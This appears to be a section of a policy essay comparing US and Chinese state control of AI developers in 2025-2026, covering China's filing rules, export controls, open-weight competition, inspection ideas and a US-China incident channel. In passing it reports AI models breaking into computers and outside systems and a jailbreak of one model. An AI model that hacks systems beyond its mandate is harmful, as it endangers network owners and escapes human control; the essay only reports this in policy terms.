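Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling as many chips as possible, rejects the nuclear comparison because people use his chips for video games and medical imaging. The better, narrower lesson for developers is that they can report that a model breaks into computers without adding that their country must therefore dominate the field. The claim about dominance causes most of the alarm in Beijing.

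### China's civilian rules and state direction

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that China already regulates its own AI developers, contrary to the frequent claim by American opponents of regulation that it will not. China adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can fine or suspend it. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025.

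These rules show that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. They are weaker evidence that Beijing would slow down for safety, because much of their purpose is to control the AI-generated content that reaches the Chinese public. They also only partly meet the definition of civilian regulation. The regulator is not military and publishes its rules, but companies cannot count on independent courts or a free press to challenge its actions.

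The Chinese state also directs AI companies in less formal ways. It owns "golden shares" (small stakes with special rights) in leading firms and can steer government purchases and computing power towards companies that cooperate. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it makes formal nationalization less likely, since officials can get most of what they want without it. Seizing a laboratory might also drive away its best researchers.

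The steering became much tighter in 2026:

| When | What the Chinese government did |
|---|---|
| From early 2026 | Restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists |
| April | Ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders |
| June | Tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology or data |
| June and July | Discussed limits on foreign access to top models, and treating theft of AI technology as a national-security offence |
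| September | Extended travel limits to some executives' families |
| October | Proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies |

Prior (2026) reports in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that new rules let Chinese authorities stop some engineers and company founders from leaving the country.

Five years of civilian rules did not keep national-security control out of Chinese AI. It is harder to tell whether they kept security agencies out. As far as outsiders can see, civilian ministries exercised most of the control. The commerce ministry led the summer meetings, with the state planning agency present, and the planning agency gave the order on Manus. This closely resembles Washington, where the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. But China's intelligence services do not publish what they ask of companies, and the filing system was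 not designed to restrain them. China is therefore a poor test of the lesser-evil argument, although it shows that civilian rules and security control can grow at the same time.

The Chinese export proposal was in one respect narrower than the American order of June 2026, which covered any use by a foreigner. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would cover transfers of the underlying technology. Within days of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

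### What rivalry leaves open

Rivalry with China cannot by itself explain why American policy changed so much between 2025 and 2026, because the rivalry existed in both years. In 2025 the Trump administration cited it as a reason to deregulate, but by the following summer the administration was holding back American models. The main new factors were what those models could do to computer networks and, in Anthropic's case, a bitter dispute with the Pentagon.

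Officials cited China among their reasons for both the June order and the pause in cryptography research. But the June order also applied to citizens of friendly countries, and the August framework exempted Chinese open-weight models, which is odd for a policy driven mainly by fear of China.

Britain responded more openly to the same models, which also suggests that domestic institutions affect how a government acts on its fear. But Britain is a weak comparison because it has so few frontier developers to control.

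Rivalry can also weaken the case for security control. The day after the export order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was deliberate. The advertising may have been a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model long before. Their figures on demand are more persuasive. Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. If Washington makes American models unreliable for foreign customers, more of those customers will choose Chinese models. An official who cares most about beating China therefore has a reason to prefer published rules that customers can plan around.

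### Limits that both sides could check

Governments might also reduce the competitive pressure itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could check that the other had stopped. But it argues that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, since a country that can prove its data centre only runs consumer services is less likely to have it sabotaged. It also suggests, while acknowledging that the idea is speculative, that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a project broke the agreed limits, without revealing trade secrets.

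A domestic regulator could help inspectors, who need reliable records of who is training what. A civilian agency with a reporting duty would already have those records, and it could share a limited set of facts with another country more easily than an intelligence agency that classifies its files.

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on something much smaller, a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had discussed the idea days earlier, in September 2026 (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026; Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

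In November Bessent said that the wider talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The channel could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters a good deal in a security dilemma. But it doesn't limit what either side builds, so it gives officials little reason to relax their controls.

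### Evidence that would separate the two views

If rivalry decides everything, American officials should tighten control over American developers after Chinese advances. If domestic events matter more, they should do it after something goes wrong at home. The record so far is short:

| Development | Where | What US officials did next about American developers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | China | Continued to remove rules |
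| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | United States | Expanded voluntary testing, then issued an executive order |
| Report of a Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | United States | Forced two models offline |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | China | Lifted the export order within three weeks |
| Models break into outside systems, summer 2026 | United States | Asked for self-policing and created a task force under the intelligence director |
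| Discoveries about encryption, autumn 2026 | United States | Asked companies to pause their research |

Each tightening of control followed American developments, and Chinese advances came before looser control or no change. This favours the domestic view, but there are only six cases and some overlap. Anthropic's repairs to Fable, for example, explain the end of the export order better than GLM-5.2 does. Officials may also have feared American capabilities mainly because China could steal or copy them.

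A harder test would come if a Chinese developer released an open-weight model with hacking skills like those of Mythos, which is likely before long given the six- or seven-month gap in October. Washington might take closer control of American laboratories to protect their lead, or it might drop its release limits on the grounds that attackers already have the capability and American companies need to sell. Rivalry could explain either response, so people who think it decides everything should say in advance which one they expect.

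A federal statute would allow a more direct test of the lesser-evil argument. Suppose Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act and China then makes an alarming advance. If officials restrict American models only through the new procedure, or try another route and lose in court, domestic law will have constrained them despite foreign pressure. If they return to export law and the courts allow it, the sceptics will have been right about the strong form of the argument.
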